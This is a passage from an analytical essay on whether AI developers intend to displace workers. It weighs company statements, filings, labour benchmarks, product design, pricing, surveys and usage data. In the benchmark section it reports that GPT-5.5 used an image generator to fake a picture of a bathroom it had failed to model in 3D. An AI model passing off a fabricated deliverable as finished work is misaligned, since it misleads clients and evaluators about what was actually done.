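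Mechanize's founders have also answered their critics. Besiroglu told TechCrunch in April 2025 that wages might rise for people whose work complements AI, and that where wages fell, people could also draw income from rents, dividends and government welfare. That reply is about whether people would be poor, and it depends on their owning assets or living under a generous government. He thereby conceded that many might not earn much from work. *The future of AI is already written*, a later essay by the founders, argues that full automation is inevitable, so companies can mainly influence how soon it happens. Even if they are right, people can intend a result that would have happened without them, and Mechanize set out to make this one happen sooner.

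None of this shows what other companies want. Mechanize is a supplier to AI developers, and its founders presented their strategy partly as a bet against the view that most of AI's value comes from “geniuses in a data center” rather than from ordinary labour. Its investors included Patrick Collison, who runs the payments company Stripe, and Sholto Douglas, then a researcher at Anthropic. Their investments are some evidence of what they personally were willing to support, but do not make full automation the policy of either company.

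### SpaceX's $28.5 trillion market

An AI company that claims a market of many trillions of dollars did not necessarily start from wages, as Mechanize did. SpaceX filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on May 20, less than a month before its shares began trading. It put its total addressable market, the revenue it would have if it won every possible customer, at $28.5 trillion and called it the largest in human history. That is about a quarter of the world economy, which Axios' *SpaceX's galaxy math* (2026) puts at nearly $111 trillion.

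AI accounts for $26.5 trillion of the total. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *Top analyst* that SpaceX divided this into $2.4 trillion for AI infrastructure, $760 billion for consumer subscriptions, $600 billion for digital advertising and $22.7 trillion for “enterprise applications”. Keith Snyder, an equities analyst Osmonbekov interviewed, said he had “absolutely no idea” how the company arrived at its total.

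The newsletter Cape Fear Advisors tried to reconstruct SpaceX's figures. Some of the smaller ones turn out to be simple multiplications. If 5.5 billion people outside China and Russia each paid $11.75 a month for an AI subscription, they would spend about $776 billion a year, which is close to SpaceX's figure for consumers. For enterprise applications, the newsletter found a matching figure in one of the sources SpaceX lists in its filing, a report by an intergovernmental body called the Digital Cooperation Organization. That report values the global digital economy at about $22.7 trillion, counting all economic activity that relies on digital technology or is significantly enhanced or enabled by it, including online shopping, telecommunications, streaming subscriptions and digital banking.

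The match is probably not a coincidence, but that is an inference. In explaining its AI estimates, SpaceX mentions forecasts of demand for computing power and its internal assumptions, neither of which obviously leads to this number. SpaceX also says that it excluded China and Russia from its global estimates, whereas the organisation's figure covers the whole world. If SpaceX did copy the figure, it apparently did not subtract those two countries from the biggest item on its list.

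If the newsletter is right, the $22.7 trillion includes some wages, as any measure of economic activity does, but it is not an estimate of the wages that AI could save. A critic could easily mistake it for a sign that SpaceX hopes to take over more than a third of the world's paid work, since it is about 38% of Mechanize's figure for world pay, but that would be comparing online shops' revenue with everyone's salaries.

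SpaceX would also face little consequence if the claim were wrong, even though it appears in a document that carries legal liability. The company introduced the claim with “We believe”, warned that its market estimates “may prove to be inaccurate”, and told readers not to give its market data “undue weight”. Cape Fear Advisors adds that SpaceX has almost no revenue from enterprise applications, and that conventional forecasts put the whole enterprise software market at $1.1 trillion to $1.4 trillion in 2030. SpaceX's figure is evidence that the company thought a very large AI market would appeal to investors, but it is very weak evidence of whether the company needs its customers to employ fewer people.

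### Anthropic's prospectus

According to the cover of its prospectus, filed on October 26, 2026, Anthropic's public-benefit purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. As a Delaware public benefit corporation, Anthropic must balance its stockholders' financial interests against that purpose and against the interests of people whom its conduct materially affects. A copywriter who loses her job to Claude might well be one of those people. But she could not sue to enforce this requirement, because Delaware law allows only stockholders with a large enough stake to do so, and the directors owe no duty to her.

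The law requires Anthropic to report periodically on how it has served the people it affects. In *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) says these disclosures describe effort rather than results. Chakravorti, dean of global business at Tufts University's Fletcher School, keeps his own register of AI's harms and wants the company to publish a second document on the harms to people other than investors. He finds that the prospectus presents job displacement as a possible cost to Anthropic.

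That is evidence of foresight, but not very strong evidence, because the filing lists so many other risks. The risk section takes up about 30% of the filing. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, compares its 69,800 words with the 15,600 in the equivalent section of Meta's filing. A company loses little by adding a risk to such a list but may be sued for leaving one out, so its lawyers have strong reason to include any risk they can think of. Listing job displacement shows that somebody at Anthropic considered it possible and thought investors ought to know.

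A company that lists displacement as a risk may still depend on it for revenue. Tobacco companies warn investors about lawsuits over smoking while selling cigarettes. Anthropic could likewise earn money from customers who cut their payrolls and still worry that the cuts will lead to regulation or a public backlash. Chakravorti writes that investors expect the company to make money because its customers become more productive. But an agency's productivity rises whether its ten copywriters produce more or six of them produce as much as all ten did before, so customers could become more productive with or without cutting jobs.

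Mowshowitz finds a more definite plan in Anthropic's filing. He says its core is “closing the loop”, meaning that the company's AI systems help to build better ones, and that the company maintains it will otherwise lose to its rivals. This appeal to competition fits the claim that the market selects products regardless of what their developers prefer. As at OpenAI, the most explicit target for automation is AI research itself. Mowshowitz also thinks Anthropic plays down the dangers of AI to sound as normal as possible. The law punishes false statements and misleading omissions, but it leaves companies considerable freedom over what to emphasize.

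In August 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that Anthropic was preparing to tell investors that its addressable market exceeded $30 trillion. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic wants investors to believe its ‘total addressable market’*, the estimate covers all the work that AI models could complete, which makes it much closer to a measure of wages than SpaceX's figure. Alex Brunicki, a venture capitalist, told Nolan that the market for a product that does such work from start to finish is “essentially the labor market for that work output”. But Brunicki was interpreting a pitch that a newspaper had described in advance, so his words are not evidence of how Anthropic's executives think about their customers' payrolls.

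The $30 trillion figure is also hard to take literally. The hypothetical "AI employee" cost a quarter of the salary it replaced. At that price, Anthropic would have to replace $120 trillion of labour to earn that much, which is twice Mechanize's estimate of the world's total wages and about equal to the world's output. The claim makes sense only if AI costs nearly as much as the people it replaces, or if most of the work it does is work nobody currently pays for. In the second case, much of the $30 trillion would not come from displacing workers.

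Brunicki expects professional investors to build their own forecasts from current contracts and upcoming products. Nolan reports that Anthropic's revenue had reached an annual rate of over $65 billion by the end of July, and that the company reportedly hoped for close to $200 billion a year by the end of the decade. That goal is less than 1% of $30 trillion, and Anthropic might reach it by selling to firms that keep all their staff and produce more. But Mowshowitz puts its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, so it will need a great deal of revenue, and neither figure is enough to work out how much of that has to come out of wages.

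### Warnings, sales pitches and retreats

In May 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the industry's best-known forecast of job losses when he told Axios that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years. He said that companies like his had a duty to be honest about what was coming. Amodei has as much authority over Anthropic's products as anyone, but he was predicting job losses rather than stating them as a goal, and he presented them as a danger for governments to prepare for.

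Critics reply that such warnings are advertising, because employers will want to buy software that can do half of all junior office work. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, said in June 2025 that he disagreed with almost everything Amodei says, and suggested that the warnings supported an argument that only Anthropic should build AI. Huang has his own interests, since Nvidia sells chips to AI developers and alarm about jobs could lead to rules that slow its sales.

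The warning is convenient for Anthropic, but it may still be sincere. In the same interview, Amodei suggested that governments tax AI companies' revenue, perhaps at 3%, and redistribute the money. He acknowledged that this was not in his economic interest. Proposing a tax does not commit Anthropic to paying one, but sales pitches rarely include such proposals. The warnings may also carry some legal risk. Chakravorti notes that Anthropic tells investors its public statements about AI risks “may be used against us in litigation”. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that the company also lists Amodei's reputation as a risk factor, so he has something to lose if his forecasts look foolish.

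People who call Amodei's warning hype often intend to show that AI threatens fewer jobs than he claims. They may be right about the jobs, but their argument makes Anthropic's intentions look worse. If Amodei believes his forecast, it shows that he foresees displacement. If he makes it mainly to attract customers and investors, he must think they will pay for the prospect of replacing junior staff, and that would be evidence that displacement is the means of making money.

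In mid-2026 several AI executives retreated from predictions of mass job loss. Altman and Pachocki rejected total automation in the same period. Executives may revise a forecast because employment has held up better than they expected, or because the forecast has begun to frighten voters and regulators. To tell which reason applies, it helps to ask whether they name the evidence that changed their minds, and whether they would already have known about that evidence when they made the original prediction.

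A change of forecast also adds little evidence about a company's intent. If the company sells the same product at the same price to the same customers before and after its chief executive becomes more optimistic, it still relies on the same things to make money.

Most of these statements show that developers foresaw job losses, and the rest offer little evidence that leading developers did not. Only Mechanize's statement clearly treats displacing workers as a means to another goal, and none shows a developer willing to give up profit to see people replaced.

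| Statement | Claim it fits best | Why |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's definition of AGI in its Charter | Foreseen side effect | OpenAI commits itself to building the capability, but not to earning money from lost jobs |
| Altman and Pachocki on automating everything | Foreseen side effect | They reject total automation and expect society to need protection from “AI-driven disruptions” |
| Altman and Pachocki on competition | Selection by the market | They describe incentives that are hard to escape whatever a company wants |
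| Barnett and colleagues on full automation | Means | Automation is their route to abundance, and wages are their market |
| SpaceX's $22.7 trillion for enterprise applications | None of the five | The figure probably measures the digital economy and has no demonstrated link to saved wages |
| Anthropic's listing of job displacement as a risk | Foreseen side effect | It shows that the company considered displacement possible, whether or not its revenue depends on it |
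| Anthropic's $30 trillion market, as Nolan reports it | Means, on weak evidence | The estimate counts work that AI could do, but the explicit comparison with the labour market is an investor's |
| Anthropic's plan for AI that improves AI, as Mowshowitz reads it | Selection by the market | The company expects to lose to its rivals if it does not succeed |
| Amodei's forecast about entry-level jobs | Foreseen side effect | He presents the losses as a danger; if the forecast is mainly a sales pitch, it fits “means” better |

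## Read aims from how products are built, tested and sold

A developer's design choices may reveal more about its aims than its executives' statements do, because building a product costs far more than publishing an essay about the future of work. Outsiders can at least partly observe five such choices: the tasks a developer trains its models on, the professionals it hires to demonstrate their work, the benchmarks (standard tests) it uses, how much a product does before it checks with a person, and whether customers pay per user or per finished task. Each choice also has an explanation unrelated to replacing workers.

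### Simulated jobs and hired experts

Developers train models partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes the higher-scoring behaviour more likely. To teach a model office work this way, a developer needs a simulated office with files, software, an assignment and a way to check the result. Mechanize, the startup that wants to automate the whole economy, builds these simulations and sells them to the leading AI labs. According to its job advertisement *Junior Software Engineer*, a model might have to build a feature, deploy an application or debug a fault, and its grade serves as the reward.

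A lab that buys such simulations wants its models to complete whole pieces of work, but it may not share Mechanize's goal. A programmer's assistant also has to know how to fix bugs, and realistic bugs are the obvious practice material. The rest of the simulation would be better evidence of the lab's aim. If it contains no colleague to consult and the grade depends only on the finished code, the model learns to work alone. A lab that wanted a collaborator could simulate a programmer who changes her mind, and base part of the grade on whether she understands the code afterwards. Labs publish few of their training tasks, so outsiders can seldom tell which kind they use more.

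Developers also pay professionals to show what good work looks like. Bloomberg reported in October 2025 that OpenAI was paying more than 100 former investment bankers $150 an hour to write prompts and build financial models, the kind of models that take up much of a junior banker's work. Mercor, which recruits experts for AI developers, has them build tests of legal, medical, accounting and consulting work, according to its *APEX Benchmarks*.

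If a developer pays bankers to demonstrate a junior's work, that is good evidence that it considered how its product might affect juniors, but weak evidence that it intends to replace them. It would need the same demonstrations for a tool that only checked a junior's spreadsheet for mistakes, because it can't teach a model to spot a bad valuation without examples of good ones.

### Benchmarks made from paid work

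Older AI benchmarks resembled school exams. Several newer ones consist of paid work, so they look more like evidence of a plan to replace the people who do it.

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark that OpenAI built from 1,320 tasks in 44 occupations. OpenAI took the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of American GDP and chose the mostly digital occupations with the largest total pay in each. People in the 44 occupations together earn $3 trillion a year. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks from their own work, and each task takes an expert about seven hours on average. For a public subset of 220 tasks, other experts in the same occupation compared unlabelled work from models and people, spending over an hour on each comparison. A model's score is the share of comparisons in which its work beats or ties with the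 person's.

This scoring is careful but inexact. Two experts agreed only 71% of the time. They could also sometimes guess which work came from an AI model, because OpenAI's models often used em dashes and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

GDPval chooses occupations by total pay, a common measure of how much an occupation matters to the economy, though this can make the benchmark look like a list of payrolls worth capturing. Other benchmark builders dislike the method for reasons unrelated to workers. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, call it a mistake because AI's impact is so uneven. Their benchmark leaves out government and real estate in favour of fields where they expect the best models to matter most, such as chip design and quantitative trading.

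OpenAI's SWE-Lancer benchmark assigns a dollar value to each task. Miserendino, Wang and colleagues (2025) collected 1,488 software jobs that the expense-management company Expensify had posted on the freelance platform Upwork, with total payouts of $1 million. In 764 of them, the model has to write code that passes tests simulating a user working through the application. In the other 724, it acts as a manager and has to pick the same freelancer's proposal that the real manager picked. The researchers reported how much money each model would have "earned". These earnings can be read as fees taken from freelancers, but they are also a convenient measure of difficulty, because clients pay more for harder jobs.

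*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) measures replacement most directly. It uses 240 projects in fields such as architecture, animation and product design, most of them past work that the researchers bought from freelancers for an average of $41 per sample. The original work took an average of 29 hours and cost $633 per project. Three evaluators compare the model's deliverable with the freelancer's and vote on whether a reasonable client would accept the model's version. The share of projects that pass is called the automation rate.

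Scores on all three benchmarks have risen quickly. The later GDPval score below comes from *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), a review by the research group Epoch AI. The latest Remote Labor Index score comes from *The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026), which reports Anthropic's figure for its model Claude Fable 5.2.

| Benchmark | What counts as success | Best score at launch | Later best score |
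|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Experts rate the work at least as good as a professional's | 47.6% (2025) | 74% (February 2026) |
| SWE-Lancer, coding jobs in the public subset | The code passes the tests | 26.2% (February 2025) | 79.9% (November 2025) |
| Remote Labor Index | A reasonable client would accept the work | 2.5% (October 2025) | 41.3% (November 2026) |

Scale Labs' results page, *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, lists the work that the benchmark's projects leave out, including customer service, tutoring and anything else that requires talking to the client. The benchmark's 41.3% automation rate therefore doesn't mean that AI could replace 41.3% of freelancers. GDPval gives the model all the necessary context at the start, whereas an employee often has to work out what the boss wants. Brand and Burnham conclude that even perfect scores would not imply full automation of these professions.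 They expect workers to spend more time planning, delegating and checking.

Cost matters too. In mid-2026 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that helped to build the Remote Labor Index, let the model Claude Fable 5 spend up to $150 on each project. The model succeeded on 15.8% of them, according to the center's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. A client who tried it on every project could have paid as much as $949 per success, which is more than the average human price. With the same spending limit and a 41.3% success rate, the most a client could pay per success would be $363. The client would also need someone competent to tell the successes from the failures. An automated judge that the center tried accepted 17.9% of the work by OpenAI's GPT-5.5, while human evaluators had accepted only 6.25%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture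 of a bathroom that it had failed to model in 3D.

Epoch has tried models on its own staff's work, including graphic design and planning research projects, and graded them by the standards it applies to people. The best two scored 65%, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch*. Newer models also fell short of the standard Epoch sets for employees, as Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

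### Do solo tests steer research towards replacement?

In *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, Kulveit, Leech and colleagues argue that tests like these push the technology towards replacing people, whatever their builders intend. Researchers usually call a problem solved when a system working alone beats a person working alone. Labs compete on the scores, so they improve whatever raises them. Asking a good question, admitting doubt or helping a colleague learn doesn't raise a model's score on such a test, so labs have less reason to develop these abilities.

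Some research suggests that a model that performs well alone can work poorly with people. Kulveit and colleagues cite work by Bansal and colleagues, who found that making a model more accurate can make a human-model team perform worse, because people find it harder to predict when the model will be wrong. They also cite an experiment by Chen and Chan on creative work. When a language model commented on people's drafts, non-experts came closer to experts' quality. Having the model write the drafts instead made experts' work worse, a difference that testing the model alone would not show.

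Benchmark builders can reply that they only measure capability. Patwardhan and colleagues point out that a technology can take years or decades to spread through the economy, so testing models gives earlier notice than employment statistics do. They also estimated how much time and money experts could save by trying a model first and doing the work themselves if the result was poor, which is a measure of assistance. Mazeika and colleagues wanted to inform policymakers, and the Center for AI Safety does not sell an AI freelancer, although its partner Scale AI does sell data to AI developers. Even Kulveit and colleagues would keep solo tests as a quick and cheap first screening, followed by slower studies of real teams before a model is released.

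This reply is a better defense of the people who build benchmarks than of the labs that chase high scores. Hong and colleagues note that developers sometimes train models to do well on a particular benchmark, like a student preparing for the SAT, and Anthropic published its Remote Labor Index score to promote a new model. Once a lab trains for a score or advertises it, raising the automation rate is partly its goal, even if the benchmark's designers meant it as a warning.

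But there is little direct evidence that different tests would have led to different products. If customers will pay more for a model that works unsupervised, labs have a reason to build one regardless of which benchmarks are popular. Kulveit and colleagues propose a trial in which programmers fix real software issues with and without AI, and researchers also measure whether the programmers' unaided skills improve. The trial would show which models work well with people, but testing whether benchmarks steer what labs build would require finding out whether labs changed their training once such a score became prominent.

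### Who stays in the loop, and who pays

A product's default autonomy is how much it does without asking for approval when nobody changes the settings. A writing tool might suggest three headlines and wait, or it might write and schedule an entire campaign and then report back. High autonomy shows that the developer expects customers to value not having to supervise. This need not mean the developer aims to replace workers, because constant requests for approval are also tiresome for people who keep their jobs, such as a programmer who lets an agent run tests during lunch.

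Developers reveal more about their aims when they decide who will handle the problems a product can't solve. If a coding agent returns a task to the programmer who assigned it when it gets stuck, its developers assumed that the programmer would still be there. If it reports only to a manager who oversees dozens of agents, they left no role for the person who used to do the work.

Pricing is the best of the five sources of evidence because it connects the developer's income to the customer's staffing. Suppose a company pays $20 a month for each of its 50 programmers to use a coding assistant. The developer receives $1,000 a month, which falls to $600 if the company cuts the team to 30. Charging per user therefore gives the developer a financial reason to want its customers to keep their staff. It doesn't prove that the developer cares about jobs, because software companies charged this way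 long before generative AI. The developer could also raise the price to $35 and earn more from 30 users than it did from 50.

When the software company Intercom launched a customer-service agent called Fin in 2023, it charged 99 cents for each query that Fin resolved without a human having to finish the job. This is close to charging for displacement, but a resolved query replaces paid work only if a worker would otherwise have handled it. Fin might, for example, answer questions at three in the morning that nobody was previously paid to answer. Intercom's customers may also like the arrangement because they don't pay when Fin fails.

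Developers of general models often charge by the token, a fragment of text. Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million tokens it reads and $40 per million it writes, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). A coding job in which the model reads two million tokens and writes 100,000 therefore costs $20. The charge is the same whether a programmer delegated the job or the customer has dismissed all its programmers, so a token price is almost useless as evidence about displacement. Another company's price for a product built on the model is usually better evidence.

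### What workers want and what developers build

Products designed mainly to help workers should roughly match what workers want. Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Future of Work with AI Agents* by surveying 1,500 American workers in 104 occupations about 844 tasks and asking 52 AI experts how well current technology could do each one. Workers considered whether they enjoyed a task and whether they feared losing their jobs before rating how much they wanted an AI agent to automate it. They favoured automating 46.1% of the tasks overall, but only 17.1% in arts, design and media.

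Shao and colleagues then matched these tasks to start-ups backed by Y Combinator, a Silicon Valley investor in young companies. They found that 41% of the matches involved tasks that workers had relatively little wish to automate. AI could already do some of these tasks, which they called the "red light" zone, but could not yet do the rest well.

The 41% result is only weak evidence that start-ups override workers' wishes. Workers favoured automation for slightly less than half the tasks, so start-ups that picked tasks at random would have landed on unwanted ones roughly half the time. The result is consistent with companies paying little attention to workers' wishes, or following them slightly. It does not suggest that they seek out the work people most want to keep. Matching a company to a task also does not show whether its product does the task for workers or with them.

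The survey is better evidence of a disagreement over control. On 47.5% of tasks, workers wanted more human involvement than the experts considered technically necessary. A developer that automates as far as the technology allows will therefore often go further than workers want, even if it doesn't intend to defy them.

For *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?*, Ranjit, Zhou and colleagues (2026) surveyed 202 workers and 197 developers in the United States about 171 tasks. Both groups rated the character an AI system should have on twelve five-point scales, such as straightforward to polite and practical to imaginative. The researchers then used the language model GPT-4o to simulate both groups' answers for 10,131 tasks.

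Workers and developers differed most over politeness. Workers wanted straightforward systems, while developers intended to build polite ones. The gap averaged 1.6 points in the 16 sectors where it was significant. Workers also preferred more tolerant and more practical systems than developers planned. The two groups agreed that AI should adapt to the individual and be open to challenge.

These findings concern manners much more than jobs, since a system's bluntness, practicality or politeness doesn't determine whether it can replace its user. The sample is also limited. Ranjit and colleagues recruited developers through Prolific, a website for paid survey participants, and excluded managers. Most worked in software, data, infrastructure or machine learning, and few are likely to have decided what a leading AI company sells or how it charges.

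The same study found that tasks open to AI tend to be ones workers associate with happiness, freedom and creativity. This suggests that AI may affect work people enjoy as well as drudgery. The creativity result is the least certain because it appeared in the simulated ratings but not when the researchers repeated the analysis with only human answers.

### Patents as a record of purpose

Inventors have to describe what their inventions do, so economists have searched patents for signs of whether a technology saves labour or complements it.

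*New Frontiers* (Autor, Chin and colleagues, 2024), a study of where new kinds of work come from, compares patents with two descriptions of each occupation. One comes from a government dictionary of the tasks that workers perform, and the other from a census index of job titles, which indicate what an occupation produces. The study converts the words into numbers that represent their meaning, so that a patent mentioning "automobiles" would match a description that mentions "cars". It counts a patent as automation if it resembles an occupation's tasks, and as augmentation if it resembles the occupation's output. For example, a typesetting machine would probably match a typesetter's tasks, whereas a new kind of solar panel would match what solar installers provide.

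Between 1940 and 2018, new kinds of work appeared mainly in occupations with many augmentation patents. Employment tended to grow in those occupations and to shrink in occupations with many automation patents. But the classification is based on similarity of subject matter, not motive, and a single patent can count as both augmentation and automation.

Montobbio, Staccioli and colleagues (2022) came closer to measuring purpose in *Robots and the origin of their labour-saving impact*. They searched American robot patents from 2009 to 2018 for sentences in which a verb such as "reduce" or "replace" applied to workers or labour costs, and checked the results by hand. Only a small minority of robot patents contained such an explicit claim. The companies that held them included users of robots as well as manufacturers, so a patent holder may be an adopter as well as a developer. An explicit claim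 is good evidence that the inventor saw saving labour as a benefit, but its absence proves little, because inventors have to explain in a patent how an invention works and need not explain how it will pay for itself.

Nobody appears to have comparably sorted generative AI patents into labour-saving and labour-complementing inventions. Ranjit and colleagues used an index that matches AI patents to tasks, but it measures exposure, so it can't distinguish a tool that helps a copywriter draft from one that replaces her. Patents may also be poor evidence of developers' aims for generative AI. A patent on a faster way to train a language model describes mathematics and hardware, while the decisions that matter most for jobs come later, in training data, product design and pricing, which companies rarely patent.

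### How incentives can replace intent

In *The Turing Trap* (2022), the economist Erik Brynjolfsson, who also worked on the survey by Shao and colleagues, argues that technologists, business executives and policymakers have too much incentive to imitate human abilities and too little to extend them. His explanation does not require ill will. Researchers like human performance as a target because it is easy to recognise. Executives find it easier to put a machine into an existing process than to invent a new one. Governments tax labour more heavily than capital.

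Brynjolfsson thinks the result is bad even for growth. If an inventor had automated all the work of ancient Greece, the Greeks would have had leisure but still lived with clay pots and horse-drawn carts. Most of the later rise in living standards came from things they could not make. He calls the situation a trap because workers replaced by machines lose bargaining power, and with it the political means to change course.

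*Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo, 2020) estimates that the effective tax rate on American labour is between 25.5% and 33.5%, compared with about 10% on equipment and software in the 2010s and about 5% after the 2017 tax reform.

Treating the rates as simple mark-ups gives a rough idea of the effect. A worker who uses $100 of resources to do a task costs the employer $125.50 at the lower labour rate. A machine taxed at 5% costs less than that if it uses under $119.52 of resources, so the employer could save money by choosing a machine that uses almost 20% more resources than the worker. The estimates apply most directly to equipment and software that a firm owns. An employer that rents AI by the month deducts the fee as a business expense, as it does wages, but pays no payroll tax on it.

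Taxes influence developers indirectly, by changing what employers buy. Uncertainty can have a similar effect. Suppose two start-ups approach the advertising agency. One sells a tool that lets the agency do without a copywriter who earns $4,000 a month. The other sells a tool that helps copywriters win new business, also worth $4,000 a month on average, but the agency won't know for a year whether the new clients came from the tool or from luck. A cautious manager might pay $1,000 a month for the first tool and only $500 for the second. Investors see the first company growing twice as fast as the second. If this happens often enough, most of the surviving products will save wages, even though nobody involved was hostile to copywriters.

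In such a market, some founders who set out to help copywriters may run out of money, which removes their product without changing anyone's intentions. Others may redesign their tool to cut salaries because only that version sells. Those founders would then intend displacement as a way to make money, so incentives can explain a developer's choices without ruling out intent.

The success of some assistive products counts against a strong version of this argument. GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that launched in 2022 at $10 a month per user, had passed 20 million users by July 2025. Customers will evidently pay for tools that leave a programmer in charge. But in May 2025 GitHub added an agent that can handle a whole software issue. Incentives may have led GitHub to add it, or the company may have waited until the models were good enough.

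### Three coding products

The imaginary code-completion assistant and "AI employee" from the failure test can be compared on all five design choices, with an autonomous coding agent as an intermediate case.

| Design choice | Code-completion assistant | Autonomous coding agent | "AI employee" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training tasks | Predicting the next lines of a program | Fixing whole issues in simulated projects | Weeks of a junior programmer's assignments |
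| Hired professionals | Programmers rate suggestions | Engineers write issues and tests | Engineers record their entire working day |
| Benchmark | Time programmers save when they use it | Share of issues it fixes alone | Cost per finished project, compared with a salary |
| Default autonomy | Waits for approval of every suggestion | Works alone, then asks a programmer to review the code | Takes orders from a manager and reports when finished |
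| Price | $20 a month per programmer | By the token | $1,000 a month, advertised against a $4,000 salary |

The assistant's design choices agree with the result of the failure test, since none of them depends on customers employing fewer programmers.

The agent is the hardest to judge. Its training and benchmark look like preparation for replacing programmers, but its default settings leave the code for a programmer to review, and its price is the same whether customers keep their programmers or replace them. The developer earns more if 50 programmers each delegate five issues a day than if 30 do. The developer would also do well if a customer dismissed most of its programmers and ran the agent all night. It can profit from either outcome, which is the position Bentham called disjunctive intention.

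The developer of the "AI employee" could have innocent reasons for recording an entire working day and for giving the product high autonomy. But it also leaves out the programmer and invites customers to compare its fee with a salary. Together, these choices strengthen the earlier conclusion that displacement is probably the developer's means of making money.

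## Find out what adopters chose to do

With a product like the autonomous coding agent, customers decide whether programmers keep their jobs. Records of what people ask chatbots to do are a useful check on what executives say, because people typing a request are usually not trying to impress investors or calm voters. However, developers hold these records and choose what to publish.

### How Anthropic sorts conversations

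Since early 2025 Anthropic has published the Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use its Claude models. For each report, Anthropic samples up to a million conversations and has a Claude model sort them into five types.

Two of the types make up what Anthropic calls "automation", or delegated use. In a directive conversation, the user hands over a task and Claude completes it with little back-and-forth. In June, Anthropic (2026) gave "translate this document" as an example. In a feedback loop, the user also hands over a task but returns with corrections, for example by asking Claude to edit an email and then to make it more casual. The other three types make up "augmentation", or assisted use. The user may work through a task with Claude (task iteration), ask for an explanation (learning), or ask for comments on their own work (validation).

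*The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) found that the directive share on Claude.ai, the company's chat website, rose from 27% in the first report to 39% in the third. Delegated use had overtaken assisted use for the first time. A report that Anthropic published in January 2026 found that delegated use had fallen behind again within three months.

| Conversations from | Directive | All delegated use | All assisted use |
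|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 and January 2025 | 27% | 41% | 56% |
| August 2025 | 39% | 49% | 47% |
| November 2025 | 32% | 45% | 52% |

The remaining conversations fit none of the five types. By February 2026 the assisted share had risen slightly to 53%, according to the marketing news site PPC Land.

Anthropic thinks the underlying trend is still towards delegation, because the delegated share was higher in November than in the first report. That may be right, but the share also depends on which model classifies the conversations. When Appel and colleagues had an older Claude model classify the August conversations, it counted 45% of them as delegated instead of 49%. That difference is as large as the whole fall between August and November, and Anthropic had switched models again in between. The earlier rise in directive conversations is better supported, because it also appeared with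 the older model and across many occupations.

Appel and colleagues suggest two explanations for the rise. Better models may let people hand over more tasks, which would put the people who used to do those tasks at greater risk. Or users may be learning how to delegate, in which case the workers who adapt best may see their wages rise. A later finding counts somewhat against the second explanation. In March, Anthropic (2026) reported that people who had signed up at least six months earlier were much less likely than newer users to make directive requests, and more likely to work through a task with Claude. But early users may have been different from the start, since many of them were programmers.

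### Businesses that connect their own software

Companies can also connect their own software to Claude through an application programming interface (API), so that a program sends the requests instead of a person. Appel and colleagues found that 77% of this use was delegated in August 2025. In November the share was still about three quarters, and 64% of API requests were directive. The most common task was correcting software errors, which made up one record in ten. Office and administrative work, including sorting emails, drafting replies and processing invoices, had grown to 13%. By February 2026 the share of requests for sales outreach, such as drafting emails to potential customers, had at least doubled.

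These figures seem to show that businesses strongly prefer to hand over whole tasks, but they partly reflect how Anthropic keeps its records. Each API record contains one request and one response, with no link to earlier exchanges. If a programmer and an assistant go back and forth ten times over a bug, the records could contain ten short requests that each look like delegation. The delegated share of API use is also unstable. Anthropic reported in March that the share had “decreased sharply”, at a time when its coding agent, Claude Code, had come to supply much of the traffic. Claude Code splits a job into many small requests. PPC Land attributes the drop to a change in how workflows are classified.

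How much people delegate also varies with the product they use. When people wrote a blog post or article in Anthropic's chat products, the median conversation took 13 rounds of back-and-forth. In Claude Code, the median session that produced one had a single human prompt. When Anthropic compared sessions that ran on the same model, Claude Code users also left more decisions to it, and the company concludes that the product probably matters more than the model. This is some evidence that a developer can encourage delegation through design, though people who already want to delegate may choose Claude Code for that reason.

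### How a label can reverse the result

Using data from the Index, Jadhav and Danve (2026) reported in *The AI Skills Shift* that 78.7% of interactions were augmentation and 21.3% were automation. They concluded that people overwhelmingly use AI to enhance human work rather than replace it.

But they count feedback loops, which make up 32.5% of the total, as augmentation, reasoning that people are refining what the AI produces. Anthropic counts them as automation because the user has handed over the task and only comments on the result. Reclassifying feedback loops as automation lowers augmentation to 46.2% and raises automation to 53.8%, so a small majority of use is delegated.

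Even the corrected figures are hard to compare with Anthropic's. Subtracting directive conversations from all delegated use in the table above leaves feedback loops at 10% to 14% of Claude.ai conversations, less than half the share Jadhav and Danve report. This may be because they worked from usage patterns for 3,364 separate tasks. If they gave every task equal weight, a rare task would count as much as a common one. They also say the Index found roughly four times as much augmentation as automation, but Anthropic's figures for its first report are 56% augmentation and 41% automation.

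Neither definition is obviously right for a question about jobs. Suppose the owner of the advertising agency asks Claude for a slogan, complains that it is too long, and uses the second version. She used to work in much the same way with a junior copywriter, so this feedback loop may well replace paid work even though a person refined the result. If one of her copywriters has the same exchange, Anthropic would put it in the same category, but it may just be a faster way for him to do his own job.

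### Why delegated use need not cost anyone a job

Much of what people delegate was never paid work. In November 2025, 46% of conversations on Claude.ai were for work, 35% were personal and 19% were for coursework. Anthropic points out that a request to translate a paragraph into French counts as automation, although it leaves Claude little to decide. Without Claude, many people who make such a request would have gone without a translation instead of hiring a translator.

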